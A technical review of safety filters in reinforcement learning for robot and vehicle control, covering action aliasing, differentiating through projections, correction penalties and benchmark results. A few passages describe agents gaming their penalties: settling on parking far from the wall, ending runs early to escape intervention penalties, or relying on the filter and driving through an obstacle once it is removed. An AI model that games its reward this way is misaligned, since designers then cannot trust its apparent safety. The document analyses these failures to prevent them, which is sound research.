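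Some agents keep their skill after the filter is removed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents that could see only part of their environment trained with a filter for 1,000 episodes before the experimenters switched it off. The agents then lost the hard safety guarantee, but they continued to earn more reward than agents that had never had a filter, especially when it was phased out gradually. Rewards in these tasks were rare, and the filter had helped the agents survive long enough to find them.

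## How unsafe proposals distort policy updates

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not lower the return that training approaches in the limit. But each small training update depends on an estimate of whether a slightly different proposal would have done better than the original. If the filter maps both proposals to the same action, that difference cannot be estimated from the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and analyses how it affects learning under projection.

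### Proposals the learner cannot tell apart

When the car is 12 m from a wall and moving at 8 m/s, projection changes proposed accelerations of 0.1 and 4 m/s² to 0, so both lead to the same next state and reward.

With several action dimensions, aliasing hides only some differences between proposals. In the earlier example of two motors whose non-negative powers may add up to at most 1, projection turns both (0.9, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.7) into (0.7, 0.3), because both proposals lie on the line perpendicular to the border at that point. It turns (0.5, 0.9) into (0.3, 0.7), so the learner can still distinguish this proposal from the other two. Corners cause more aliasing than flat sides. The corner (1, 0) is the nearest admissible action to every proposal in a wedge that includes (1.5, 0.2) and (2, 0.5).

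### Filter as environment, filter as policy

A designer can include a projection in training in two ways. The first is to treat the filter as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Its critic estimates the value of proposals and must learn the filter's effect from data. The second is to treat the filter as part of the policy, so that the critic estimates the value of executed actions. The algorithm then differentiates through the projection to find how a change in the proposal would change the executed action.

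The difference matters most for deterministic policies, which output a single action π(s) instead of a distribution. Let ã be the executed action. The update averages one of these products over the visited states:

- filter as environment: ∇π(s) · ∇Q(s, a), with a = π(s)
- filter as policy: ∇π(s) · M · ∇Q(s, ã)

Here ∇π is the derivative of π with respect to the network's parameters, and ∇Q is the derivative of Q with respect to the action. The matrix M, the derivative of the projection, converts a small change in the proposal into the resulting change in the executed action.

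When the filter is part of the environment, all proposals that lead to the same executed action have the same true value. An accurate critic is therefore flat across these aliased proposals, so the policy receives no signal to move from one toward another.

With the filter in the policy, the critic keeps its slope but M removes part of it. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derived M for general constraints. For a flat border it is I − nnᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and n is the unit vector at right angles to the border. For the two motors this gives

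M = ( 0.5 −0.5 ; −0.5 0.5 )

Suppose the critic's slope at the executed action is (−2, −1), so the return would rise if both motors used less power. Multiplying by M gives (−0.5, 0.5). The update lowers the first motor's proposed power and raises the second's by the same amount, so the proposed total stays above the limit. M has lost rank because its output can only point along the border. At a corner, M is zero and the update doesn't change the policy. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) calls the same problem "zero gradient" and avoids it by separating the policy update from the enforcement of the constraints.

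If both critics were perfect, the two updates would be equal. The value of a proposal is the value of the action it leads to, so by the chain rule the slope of the first critic is M times the slope of the second. In practice, a critic is a neural network fitted to limited data and is seldom completely flat. Markgraf and colleagues point out that its errors can leave some slope where the true value has none, which may help the policy move back towards the admissible set. The matrix M removes the direction regardless of the critic's accuracy.

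They illustrate this with a quadrotor in one fixed state where the best action is admissible. They trained a critic on random actions and then updated a deterministic policy 50 times. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action. With the filter in the environment, it stayed outside the admissible set, at a point that does not project onto the best action. With the filter in the policy, it did not move towards the set's border and also missed the best action.

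### Leaving the derivative out

A designer could drop M and use the critic's slope at the executed action. Gros and colleagues show that this generally gives a biased gradient, because it counts the effect of policy changes that the filter will undo.

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) measured the effect on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal among obstacles. Both training versions used the same filter and differed only in whether the SAC update included the exact derivative of the correction or replaced it with the identity matrix. The table gives success rates on three maps the robot had not trained on.

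| Map | Exact derivative | Identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 98.8% | 89.8% |
| Narrower passages | 88.6% | 41.6% |
| New obstacle shapes and tighter gaps | 61.4% | 6.2% |

The robot's commands have three dimensions and the filter imposes a single inequality, so the exact derivative removes only one direction. A filter with many active constraints could remove more. The filter also did not guarantee safety in the real task. On the hardest map, 38.6 per cent of runs with the exact derivative ended in a collision or a fall.

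### When the two treatments give identical updates

A stochastic policy draws its proposals from a distribution, and its update does not need the slope of the critic. Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected return under projection is

∇J = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, ã) ]

The advantage A measures how much better the executed action ã turns out than the policy's average in that state, but the logarithm contains the probability density of the proposed action a.

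In the car example, projection turns 69 per cent of the proposals into exactly 0, so the distribution of executed actions has a spike at 0 and no ordinary density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues replace the projection with a smooth approximation that maps different proposals to different actions. The density of the executed action is then the density of the proposal times a factor that does not depend on the policy's parameters, so differentiating the logarithm with respect to those parameters removes the factor. Letting the approximation approach the true projection gives the formula, which is unbiased if the advantages are correct.

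An algorithm that put the executed action into the logarithm would lose information about which action the policy proposed. For a normal policy with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the derivative of the logarithm with respect to the mean is (a − 1)/4. This derivative is −0.125 for a proposal of 0.5 and +0.5 for a proposal of 3. If the algorithm used the executed action, 0, it would get −0.25 in both cases.

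The formula also shows when it makes no difference whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Some algorithms, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), estimate the advantage only from rewards and from a critic V(s) that takes the state and no action. The filter affects both in the same way under either treatment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, from the same starting parameters, the two treatments then produce identical updates at every step. For other algorithms, they prove that the best achievable return is the same, but the updates differ and may end in different local optima. They leave out PPO and SAC, which modify the basic policy gradient.

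Value-based methods have a problem of their own with projection. Gros and colleagues show that projecting the action with the highest Q-value may not give the best admissible action. Suppose the two motors have

Q(a₁, a₂) = −(1 − a₁)² − 9(1 − a₂)²

Projecting the best unconstrained action onto the admissible set does not always give the best admissible action. Here, the best action without the limit is (1, 1), and its projection (0.5, 0.5) has a value of −2.5, while the admissible action (0.1, 0.9) has a higher value of −0.9. The remedy is to mask inadmissible actions both when acting and when computing the temporal-difference error.

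### Which way the update pushes the car

Whether an update makes unsafe proposals more or less common depends on the replacement rule. The calculation below, which is not from the cited papers, shows this for the car. The policy is again normal with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2, and only accelerations from −4 to 0 m/s² are admissible. The reward for a single step is the executed acceleration, so braking less gives a higher reward.

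Let p(a) be the density of the proposals and e(a) the average acceleration that the car carries out when the agent proposes a. Between −4 and 0, e(a) = a. Below −4, the controls clip the proposal, so e(a) = −4. Above 0, e(a) = r, the average substitute, which is 0 under projection, −2 under a uniform draw and −4 under full braking. The expected reward is

J(μ) = ∫ p(a) e(a) da

Raising μ shifts the whole density to the right, so ∂p/∂μ = −∂p/∂a. Integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to e. Because e jumps from 0 to r at the border, a separate term appears there:

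dJ/dμ = P(−4 < a < 0) + p(0) · r

The first term comes from proposals that pass the filter unchanged. If μ rises slightly, each of these accelerations rises by the same amount. The second term comes from proposals that cross the border. Before the rise, they would have been carried out as almost 0, but now the filter replaces them with an action worth r on average. Here P(−4 < a < 0) is 0.302 and p(0) is 0.176.

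| Replacement rule | Average substitute r | Term from passing proposals | Term from the jump | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0 | 0.302 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Uniform draw | −2 | 0.302 | −0.352 | −0.05 |
| Full braking | −4 | 0.302 | −0.704 | −0.40 |

Projection therefore pushes the policy further into unsafe proposals, while a uniform draw pulls it back slightly and full braking does so strongly. The gradient under projection is correct because coasting is the best admissible action for this reward, and a higher mean makes the car coast more often. But the reward does not discourage the policy from overshooting.

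| Mean of the policy | Proposals rejected | Projection | Uniform draw | Full braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31% | +0.62 | +0.27 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 69% | +0.30 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 93% | +0.07 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 99% | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

If the standard deviation stays at 2, the mean under projection keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Under a uniform draw, the mean settles at about 0.5, where the filter still rejects 60 per cent of proposals. Under full braking, it settles at about −1.3, where the filter rejects 26 per cent. A narrower policy can avoid rejections with its mean closer to the border. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean under a uniform draw settles at about −0.55, and the filter rejects 13 per cent of proposals.

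The single-step reward leaves out the two seconds of full braking that must follow if the car coasts. An agent that learns from the whole run would account for this braking, so its gradient under projection could be smaller or even negative.

An algorithm that differentiates through the filter can easily miss the term from the jump, because it captures only how e(a) changes smoothly on either side of the border. It would compute +0.30 for all three rules, which would push the policy in the wrong direction under full braking. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that such gradients become biased when the quantity being optimised is discontinuous, so it requires a filter without jumps. Projection onto a convex set meets this requirement.

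A deterministic policy that proposes an acceleration well above 0 gets no learning signal under any of the three rules. Around a proposal of 3, e(a) is constant at 0, −2 or −4, depending on the rule, so a small change in the proposal does not change the executed action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, make the same point about fallbacks, where the executed action no longer depends on the policy once the filter takes over. Exploration noise helps only if it sometimes moves the proposal back across the border.

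### Putting the missing direction back

The usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. A constant penalty makes all corrections equally bad, so Markgraf and colleagues use one that grows with the size of the correction:

h = w · |a − ã|²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The critic learns from the reduced reward, so its values are no longer flat and decrease as proposals get further from the admissible set.

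A reward penalty does not correct M when the filter is part of the policy, because M multiplies the critic's slope whatever the reward is. Earlier work therefore added the squared distance, which Markgraf and colleagues call the per-sample loss, to the quantity that the policy update minimises. For the car with w = 1, a proposal of 3 m/s² has a loss of 9, and its slope of 6 moves the proposal down towards 0. Both the loss and its slope are zero there, so the loss can move a proposal to the border but not beyond it. It also does not account for the executed action's effect on later steps.

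As a remedy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, an additional network that estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties for a given proposal. Its gradient enters the policy update without passing through M.

In the car example, suppose the agent will propose an acceleration of 0 at the next step. If it coasts now, only full braking will be admissible then, and the penalty will be 4² = 16. If it brakes at 2 m/s² now, accelerations up to −1.44 will be admissible and the penalty will be about 2. If it brakes fully now, a proposal of 0 will be admissible and the penalty will be zero. The per-sample loss is the same for all three actions because all are admissible now. The penalty critic predicts smaller penalties for braking, so it can move the policy into the interior of the admissible set.

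### Four tasks and two algorithms

Markgraf and colleagues tested these variants on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- holding a quadrotor in position in a vertical plane
- steering a point to a goal past three obstacles (Seeker)
- running a battery and a heat pump in a building at low cost while keeping the temperature comfortable

They used TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, and A2C, which has a stochastic one. They trained each variant seven times and tested each trained policy on ten random seeds. They tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the average returns for TD3, with the best of these weights for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

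| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better than treating it as part of the policy in every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several training runs with the filter in the policy never converged. This fits the argument that a learned critic is rarely perfectly flat, whereas M always removes a direction.

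Both remedies for the filter as policy raised the return in all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the building, and the per-sample loss did better on Seeker. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to where the best safe action lies. In the balancing tasks, it is often in the interior of the admissible set, which the per-sample loss cannot reach. On Seeker, the shortest path passes close to an obstacle, so the best safe action is usually on the border and the per-sample loss is enough. In their significance tests, at least one remedy matched or beat the reward penalty in every task.

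These comparisons favour the remedies somewhat, because each remedy had four chances to do well and the unmodified versions had one. Results also varied widely. On Seeker, the standard deviation was about 20 for most variants, more than the difference between the two remedies.

The effect of the reward penalty was sensitive to its weight, and a policy that never triggers the filter can still perform poorly. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 eliminated the filter's interventions but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the building, a weight of 1 also eliminated them but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

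For A2C, the two treatments gave the same returns, as the proof implies. The remedies helped most on the pendulum, where the unmodified algorithm scored −177. The reward penalty improved this to −24.6 at its best weight, and the score reached −7.1 with the per-sample loss, which pulled the policy's mean towards the admissible set. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty did better, scoring −50.3 against −58.6 for the per-sample loss. On Seeker, unmodified A2C reached −19.5, better than any version of TD3, and every remedy worsened its return. A reward penalty with a weight of 1 also raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100 per run.

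The reward penalty and the penalty critic should also be equivalent for A2C. Their results agree in three tasks but differ in the building task. At a weight of 1, the filter intervened 4.7 times per run with the reward penalty and never with the penalty critic, although the returns were close. The equivalence proof does not explain this difference.

### Keeping part of the lost direction

*SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the derivative instead of adding a penalty to M's output. It keeps the exact projection for every executed action, but during training it first passes the policy's output through a softened projection. This softened projection allows violations but penalizes them by an amount set by κ. For a single flat boundary, its derivative keeps 1/(1 + κ) of the component that the exact projection removes.

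In the motor example, the critic's slope (−2, −1) is the sum of (−0.5, 0.5) along the border and (−1.5, −1.5) perpendicular to it. With κ = 4, the softened derivative keeps all of the first component and a fifth of the second, which gives (−0.8, 0.2). The proposed total now falls, so the policy moves back towards the admissible set. A higher κ brings the softened projection closer to the real one but weakens this signal, and Li and colleagues raise κ during training.

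In simulated tests, three partners carried a shared load through gates and corridors. Adding the exact filter to a standard algorithm reduced collisions by 98.5 per cent but also lowered the success rate from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. The softened derivative brought success back up to about 68 per cent, averaged over the nine scenarios, and reduced the average size of the corrections by 85 per cent.

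Cao and colleagues soften the intervention itself. Their policy executes a mixture of the agent's proposal and a safe controller's action:

ã = (1 − λ) · a + λ · a_safe

The weight λ on the safe controller's action rises from 0 to 1 as the state becomes more dangerous. The derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is 1 − λ, so the learning signal fades gradually and disappears only when the safe controller has full control. Mixing also multiplies the variance of the executed action by (1 − λ)², which limits exploration near danger. The rule for choosing λ limits the probability of an unsafe action and relies on an approximation, so a hard guarantee still requires a separate check of the mixed action.

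### What differentiating through the filter costs

Treating the filter as part of the policy takes much more computation than treating it as part of the environment. In the TD3 experiments of Markgraf and colleagues, it made 10,000 training steps take 3.6 times as long on Seeker, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and about 12 times as long on the quadrotor and building tasks. The per-sample loss and the penalty critic changed these ratios little. A filter in the environment requires one projection per step and no derivative. Moving it into the policy means that actions also have to be projected, and the projection differentiated, during the network updates.

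The ratio depends on how complicated the projection is. On Seeker, the filter only has to find the nearest point in a given set of actions. In the other tasks, it has to ensure that a set of possible next states lies inside a control invariant set, which adds many variables to the optimisation problem.

Several recent methods reduce this computation. Cinun and Hu combine thousands of safety conditions into one inequality, for which a short formula gives both the correction and its derivative. One filter call took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 30.5 milliseconds when a solver handled the conditions separately. For 100 calls at once, the times were 2.5 milliseconds and 2.5 seconds. The combined inequality is slightly stricter than the separate conditions, so the filter sometimes corrects more than necessary. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) keeps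 the solver but approximates the derivative, and proves that training still converges under its assumptions. *FAITH* (2026) replaces the solver with a network trained to imitate the projection. This is fast, but the output is safe only up to the network's learning error.

The extra computation is needed mainly during training, and some designers accept it. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained a policy through a projection layer for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. The quadrotor flew a looping manoeuvre without a violation, and the policy outperformed every method they compared it with. The exact derivative may account for only part of the improvement, because their filter was also less restrictive than usual. They had first trained a backup policy to enlarge the set of states from which the quadrotor can recover.

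## What to record and what to penalise during training

A designer who treats the filter as part of the environment still has to decide what the agent should learn when the filter overrides its action. The learning tuple holds one action, but an overridden step involves both a proposed action and an executed one. The designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward.

### Four records of one overridden step

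Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 8 m/s, the agent proposes an acceleration of 3 m/s², and the filter replaces this with a random admissible action, −2 m/s². Half a second later the car is 8.25 m from the wall at 7 m/s. The reward is again the executed acceleration, and each correction incurs a penalty of 1.

| Option | Recorded action (m/s²) | Recorded reward |
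|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 3 | −2 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 3 | −3 |
| Executed action | −2 | −2 |
| Both, as two tuples | 3 and −2 | −3 and −2 |

Every tuple also contains the true state and next state. The options are identical if the filter accepts the proposed action, and they hardly differ under discrete masking, where the policy can only choose admissible actions. A continuous mask transforms almost every action, including admissible ones, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that recording the transformed action makes learning inconsistent.

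The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the critic on the executed action, because the value function would otherwise credit outcomes to actions that never took place. But in the filtered environment, proposing an unsafe acceleration of 3 m/s² leads to a random admissible action, so the proposal has a well-defined value. That value becomes wrong only if someone removes the filter. Whether it is better to record the proposed or the executed action depends on the learning algorithm.

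### Why the executed action can mislead PPO

On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the recorded actions were sampled from the current policy. The car's usual policy has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is +0.5 for the proposed action of 3 and −0.75 for the executed action of −2. If the step turns out worse than expected, recording the proposed action makes the update lower the mean, towards the admissible actions. Recording the executed action instead makes the update raise the mean, so the agent will propose inadmissible actions even more often.

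Using the executed actions causes a second error. When actions come from the policy, the derivative averages zero, so a critic whose estimates are all slightly too low does not bias the update. In this example, the executed actions average −1.77 under a uniform draw, which makes the derivative average −0.69, and the same critic error then pushes the mean in one direction. The derivative averages −0.35 under projection and −1.04 under full braking, so the bias grows as the filter changes the proposals more.

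Off-policy algorithms such as TD3, SAC and DQN learn the value of an action regardless of what chose it, so recording the executed action gives them accurate data. But their critic is then never trained on inadmissible actions and must estimate their values without data. If it overestimates an action's value, the policy keeps proposing that action. Some designers therefore record the proposed action instead. For example, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) trains a SAC agent that executes a fallback but stores the action it proposed.

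### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on two stabilisation tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a quadrotor in place in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They used TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with both continuous and discrete actions, each with ten random seeds. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. Within each task, all filters used the same control invariant set, so differences in verification cannot explain the results.

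No filtered agent broke the safety rule. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with a uniform draw performed better than projection or masking. The differences were clearer on the quadrotor. The table shows the average quadrotor reward in 30 test runs after training, with the intervention rate in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better. These agents recorded the proposed action without a penalty.

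| Algorithm | Uniform draw | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.25 (0.26) | −0.16 (0.03) |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (0.23) | −0.31 (0.47) | −0.43 (0.57) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.34 (0.46) | −0.25 (0.28) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0.00) | −0.09 (0.12) | −0.15 (0.14) |

With SAC, the uniform draw scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. The rates for masking cannot be compared with the others because a mask has no proposals to override. Krasowski and colleagues instead compared the average size of the admissible set during a run with its size at the target position.

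The uniform draw won on average, but not with TD3 or continuous PPO. TD3 did best with masking, although masking's lead over the uniform draw is no larger than the standard deviation of either result. With continuous PPO, a fallback controller did best at −0.27, followed by projection, and the uniform draw came third of four rules. The same fallback scored −0.26 with TD3, slightly worse than projection.

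Without a filter, TD3 scored −0.90 with a violation rate of 0.95, and SAC and continuous PPO did about as badly. Unfiltered discrete PPO scored −0.11 with no violations in the test, slightly better than any filtered version in the table. Much of the filters' large average advantage in reward therefore comes from algorithms that barely learned the task without a filter.

The next table compares the four records for the uniform draw, again on the quadrotor.

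| Algorithm | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (0.23) | −0.28 (0.10) | −0.43 (0.86) | −0.36 (0.41) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (0.02) | −0.11 (0.00) | −0.42 (0.82) | −0.38 (0.32) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.21 (0.13) | −0.18 (0.07) | −0.21 (0.06) |
| SAC | −0.15 (0.05) | −0.15 (0.05) | −0.15 (0.05) | −0.16 (0.05) |

Recording the executed action left both versions of PPO dependent on the filter in more than four fifths of steps. The choice hardly mattered for TD3 and SAC. The penalty performed best on average, but its benefit in these test runs came from PPO, whose results also varied widely between runs.

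Krasowski and colleagues report that recording the executed action improves results with projection and worsens them with replacement, probably because projection changes the proposed action less. In the test runs with projection, only the off-policy algorithms benefited. TD3 improved from −0.25 to −0.21 and DQN from −0.09 to −0.06, while continuous PPO fell from −0.31 to −0.44. Continuous PPO with projection also did worse on the pendulum, scoring −1.14 with the executed action and −0.06 with the proposed one. They advise recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

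They advise against projection unless a suitable barrier function or predictive controller already exists. Small numerical errors sometimes left their optimisation problem without a solution, so the filter also needed a stored plan or a fallback. Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a resting position inside the safe set, so avoiding the filter rarely conflicts with doing the task, which favours penalties.

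### Earlier evidence from 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, had already found the same weakness in PPO. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using PPO and SAC with ten seeds per configuration. On the pendulum, PPO reached a return of 988 out of 1,000 when it recorded the proposed action and 851 when it recorded the executed action. Without the filter, the return of the policy trained on executed actions fell to 307.

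In a two-dimensional docking task with a fallback, PPO docked in 85 per cent of test runs when it learned from the actions it proposed and in none when it learned from the actions executed. SAC hardly ever docked under any configuration, so the docking task gives no useful evidence about which actions SAC should record. On the pendulum, SAC scored about 984 whether it learned from proposed or executed actions.

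Penalties had mixed effects on the success rate. In the same docking task, a penalty reduced PPO's interventions from 242 per run to about 1, while the success rate rose slightly to 88 per cent. With a different filter, which simulated the fallback's path instead of using a precomputed safe set, the penalty lowered the success rate from 92 to 73 per cent. With the same simulating filter in three dimensions, it raised the success rate from 50 to 89 per cent.

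Hamilton and colleagues judged policies mainly by how well they worked with the filter switched off. By that measure, the most consistent agents had trained without a filter and received a penalty for each violation. A designer who trains in a simulator, where violations do no harm, may therefore need the filter only after training. Training without the filter on a real machine is unsafe.

### Penalties on a drone

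Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also record the proposed action, since they use PPO, and penalise the squared correction with weight α. Before the penalty, the reward is at most 1 per step. They varied α for the quadrotor that flies a figure of eight and repeated part of the comparison on a real drone with a simpler flight path. In the table, "command changes" measures how abruptly the drone's commands varied. The maximum return is 250 in the simulator and 375 on the drone.

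| Training | Return, simulator | Return there without filter | Return, real drone | Command changes, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 263.5 | 237.3 |
| No filter, penalty of 1 per violation | 199.1 | 206.8 | 311.7 | 143.8 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 314.2 | 234.8 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 316.1 | 199.9 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 305.5 | 154.0 |
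| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | – | – |

With the filter on, α made little difference in the simulator. Even the drop at α = 100 is within normal variation, since the standard deviations are about 14. The collapse at low weights without the filter is far larger. On the drone, where repeated flights varied much less, α = 10 was clearly worse than α = 1, although the flight was smoother.

The agent that trained without a filter but was penalised for violations came within 5 points of the best filtered agent on the drone and flew more smoothly, so most of the gain on hardware did not require a filter during training. The filter did make training safer. In the simulator used to prepare for the real flights, the filtered agent with α = 1 violated a constraint in 6.3 per cent of training steps, compared with 14.3 per cent for this unfiltered agent.

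A filter with a hard guarantee would have allowed no constraint violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the constraints so that the filter's optimisation problem always had a solution. For the drone, they also set the bound on model error at three standard deviations above the mean, because the largest measured errors were outliers.

### Penalties on a humanoid robot

A penalty cannot teach an agent to avoid a danger the agent cannot observe. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, show how much this matters. They continued training two existing controllers, TWIST2 and SONIC, which make a humanoid robot follow a prescribed movement, and added obstacles in the way of some movements. They tested five kinds of training with the same filter switched on, using three seeds for each.

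| Continued training | Time in violation, TWIST2 | Tracking error, TWIST2 (cm) | Time in violation, SONIC | Tracking error, SONIC (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.8% | 4.08 | 20.5% | 7.11 |
| Filter only | 19.3% | 3.77 | 14.2% | 12.63 |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 5.45 | 13.4% | 13.57 |
| Filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 3.54 | 12.4% | 12.53 |
| Filter, penalties and information | 1.7% | 4.33 | 11.3% | 13.07 |

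Training with the filter helped, but it gives the agent little reason to propose safer actions because of action aliasing, where the filter replaces different unsafe actions with the same safe one. Penalties give the agent a reason, but make tracking less accurate. Information about the constraints that the filter had already calculated helped more: the distance to the nearest constraint, how fast that distance was changing, and which changes to the action would break the constraint.

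Mohnot and colleagues explain the difference using the example of a ball that lies just left or just right of the hand's path. If the agent's inputs are the same in both cases, it can only learn to keep the hand back in general, not to dodge the ball on the correct side, whatever the penalty.

They then tested the full method on a Unitree G1 robot that had to reach past a basketball, with ten trials per controller. With TWIST2, the time in violation fell from 46.9 per cent after training without a filter to 8.1 per cent after training with one. Operators had to stop the robot in five of ten trials with the controller trained without the filter and in none with the other. With SONIC, the time in violation fell from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent, but the tracking error more than doubled, from 5.5 to 12.2 cm. These trials did not test penalties and constraint information separately. The filter relaxes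 its constraints when it cannot satisfy them all, so it offers no hard guarantee.

### How large the penalty should be

In theory, penalising corrections does not reduce the best performance the agent can achieve, because the agent can propose the safe action itself and the filter will let it pass. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that the best policy therefore never triggers the filter, but add that training may not find this policy. One reason is that exploration noise will push an agent that aims exactly at the border of the admissible set over it half the time.

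The car 12 m from the wall shows the effect. Suppose the filter projects positive accelerations to 0, the reward is the executed acceleration, and each correction costs a fixed penalty c. Let the policy be normal with a standard deviation fixed at 0.5. The expected reward is highest when

P(a < 0) = c · p(0)

where p is the density of the proposals. The left side is the gain from raising the mean slightly, and the right side is the cost of pushing more proposals across the border.

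| Penalty c | Best mean (m/s²) | Proposals corrected | Average executed acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.26 | 30% | −0.36 |
| 10 | −1.02 | 2% | −1.03 |
| 100 | −1.48 | 0.2% | −1.48 |

Coasting is the best admissible action for this reward. With the weakest penalty, the car coasts only because the filter corrects nearly every proposed action. With the strongest, it brakes at almost 1.5 m/s² to keep its exploration noise away from the border. Reducing that noise late in training would let it choose actions closer to the border.

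With a squared penalty of weight 1, the best mean is about 0.05. The filter still corrects 54 per cent of proposals, but by only 0.42 m/s² on average, so an engineer who looked only at the intervention rate might wrongly conclude that the penalty had failed.

The weight has to suit the scale of the task reward, so a value from one paper seldom carries over to another task. On the pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues subtracted 1 for each intervention from a step reward of at most 5. Mohnot and colleagues used a correction penalty that levels off:

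exp(−d²/σ²) − 1

Here d is the size of the correction, measured by its effect on the robot's movement, and σ sets the scale. The penalty lies between −1 and 0, so one very large correction cannot swamp the task reward. The weights were rescaled for the move from TWIST2 to SONIC, using the ratio of the two controllers' average returns.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, note that penalties alone are often sensitive to their weights and do not prevent unsafe actions during training. They train a simulated humanoid with both a barrier-based penalty and a filter, then run the real robot without the filter. This saves computation but gives up the guarantee. *Guided by Guardrails* (2025) describes an agent that trained behind a filter and learned to reach its goal but not to avoid the obstacle. When the experimenters removed the filter, the agent moved straight through the obstacle.

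If the filter is proved correct, a badly chosen penalty can harm performance but not safety. With a learned filter, it can also harm safety. In *FAITH*, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter of its original value made the system less safe.

### Avoiding the filter instead of doing the task

A car that parks far from the wall never triggers the filter. If the penalty is large compared with the reward for driving, an agent may settle on parking before it has learned to drive safely, which would still produce an excellent intervention rate. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty may fail altogether if the agent finds an unintended way to collect reward or learns a goal other than the intended one.

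An agent can also escape penalties by ending the run. In the docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, the filter limits the spacecraft's speed but does not stop it from leaving the permitted area, which ends the run and incurs a penalty of 1. Each intervention incurs a penalty of 0.001. With their discount factor of about 0.989, interventions at every step would total at most 0.09, far less than the penalty for leaving. If the designer raised the intervention penalty a hundredfold, the total could reach 8.8, and an agent that had not yet learned to avoid interventions would do better by leaving.

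On the pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to the reward at every step to keep it mostly positive, so that longer runs would usually earn more total reward than shorter ones. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds extra rewards so that the agent does not end runs early to avoid future penalties.

Too large a penalty can also make training unstable. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots without an action filter, tried safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The two largest often made the total reward negative early on, destabilised the updates and restricted exploration too much. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. The setting is very different from robot control, but any designer can check for negative rewards early in training as a warning sign.

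### A starting configuration

A reasonable first attempt is to record the proposed action, subtract a penalty for each correction, and keep the filter on after training. This suits PPO and does little harm with off-policy algorithms. If an off-policy algorithm is used with projection, recording the executed action is worth trying second. The simplest replacement rule is to substitute a fallback action. If uniform draws from the admissible set are quick to compute, they are worth testing too, since neither rule performed best with every algorithm.

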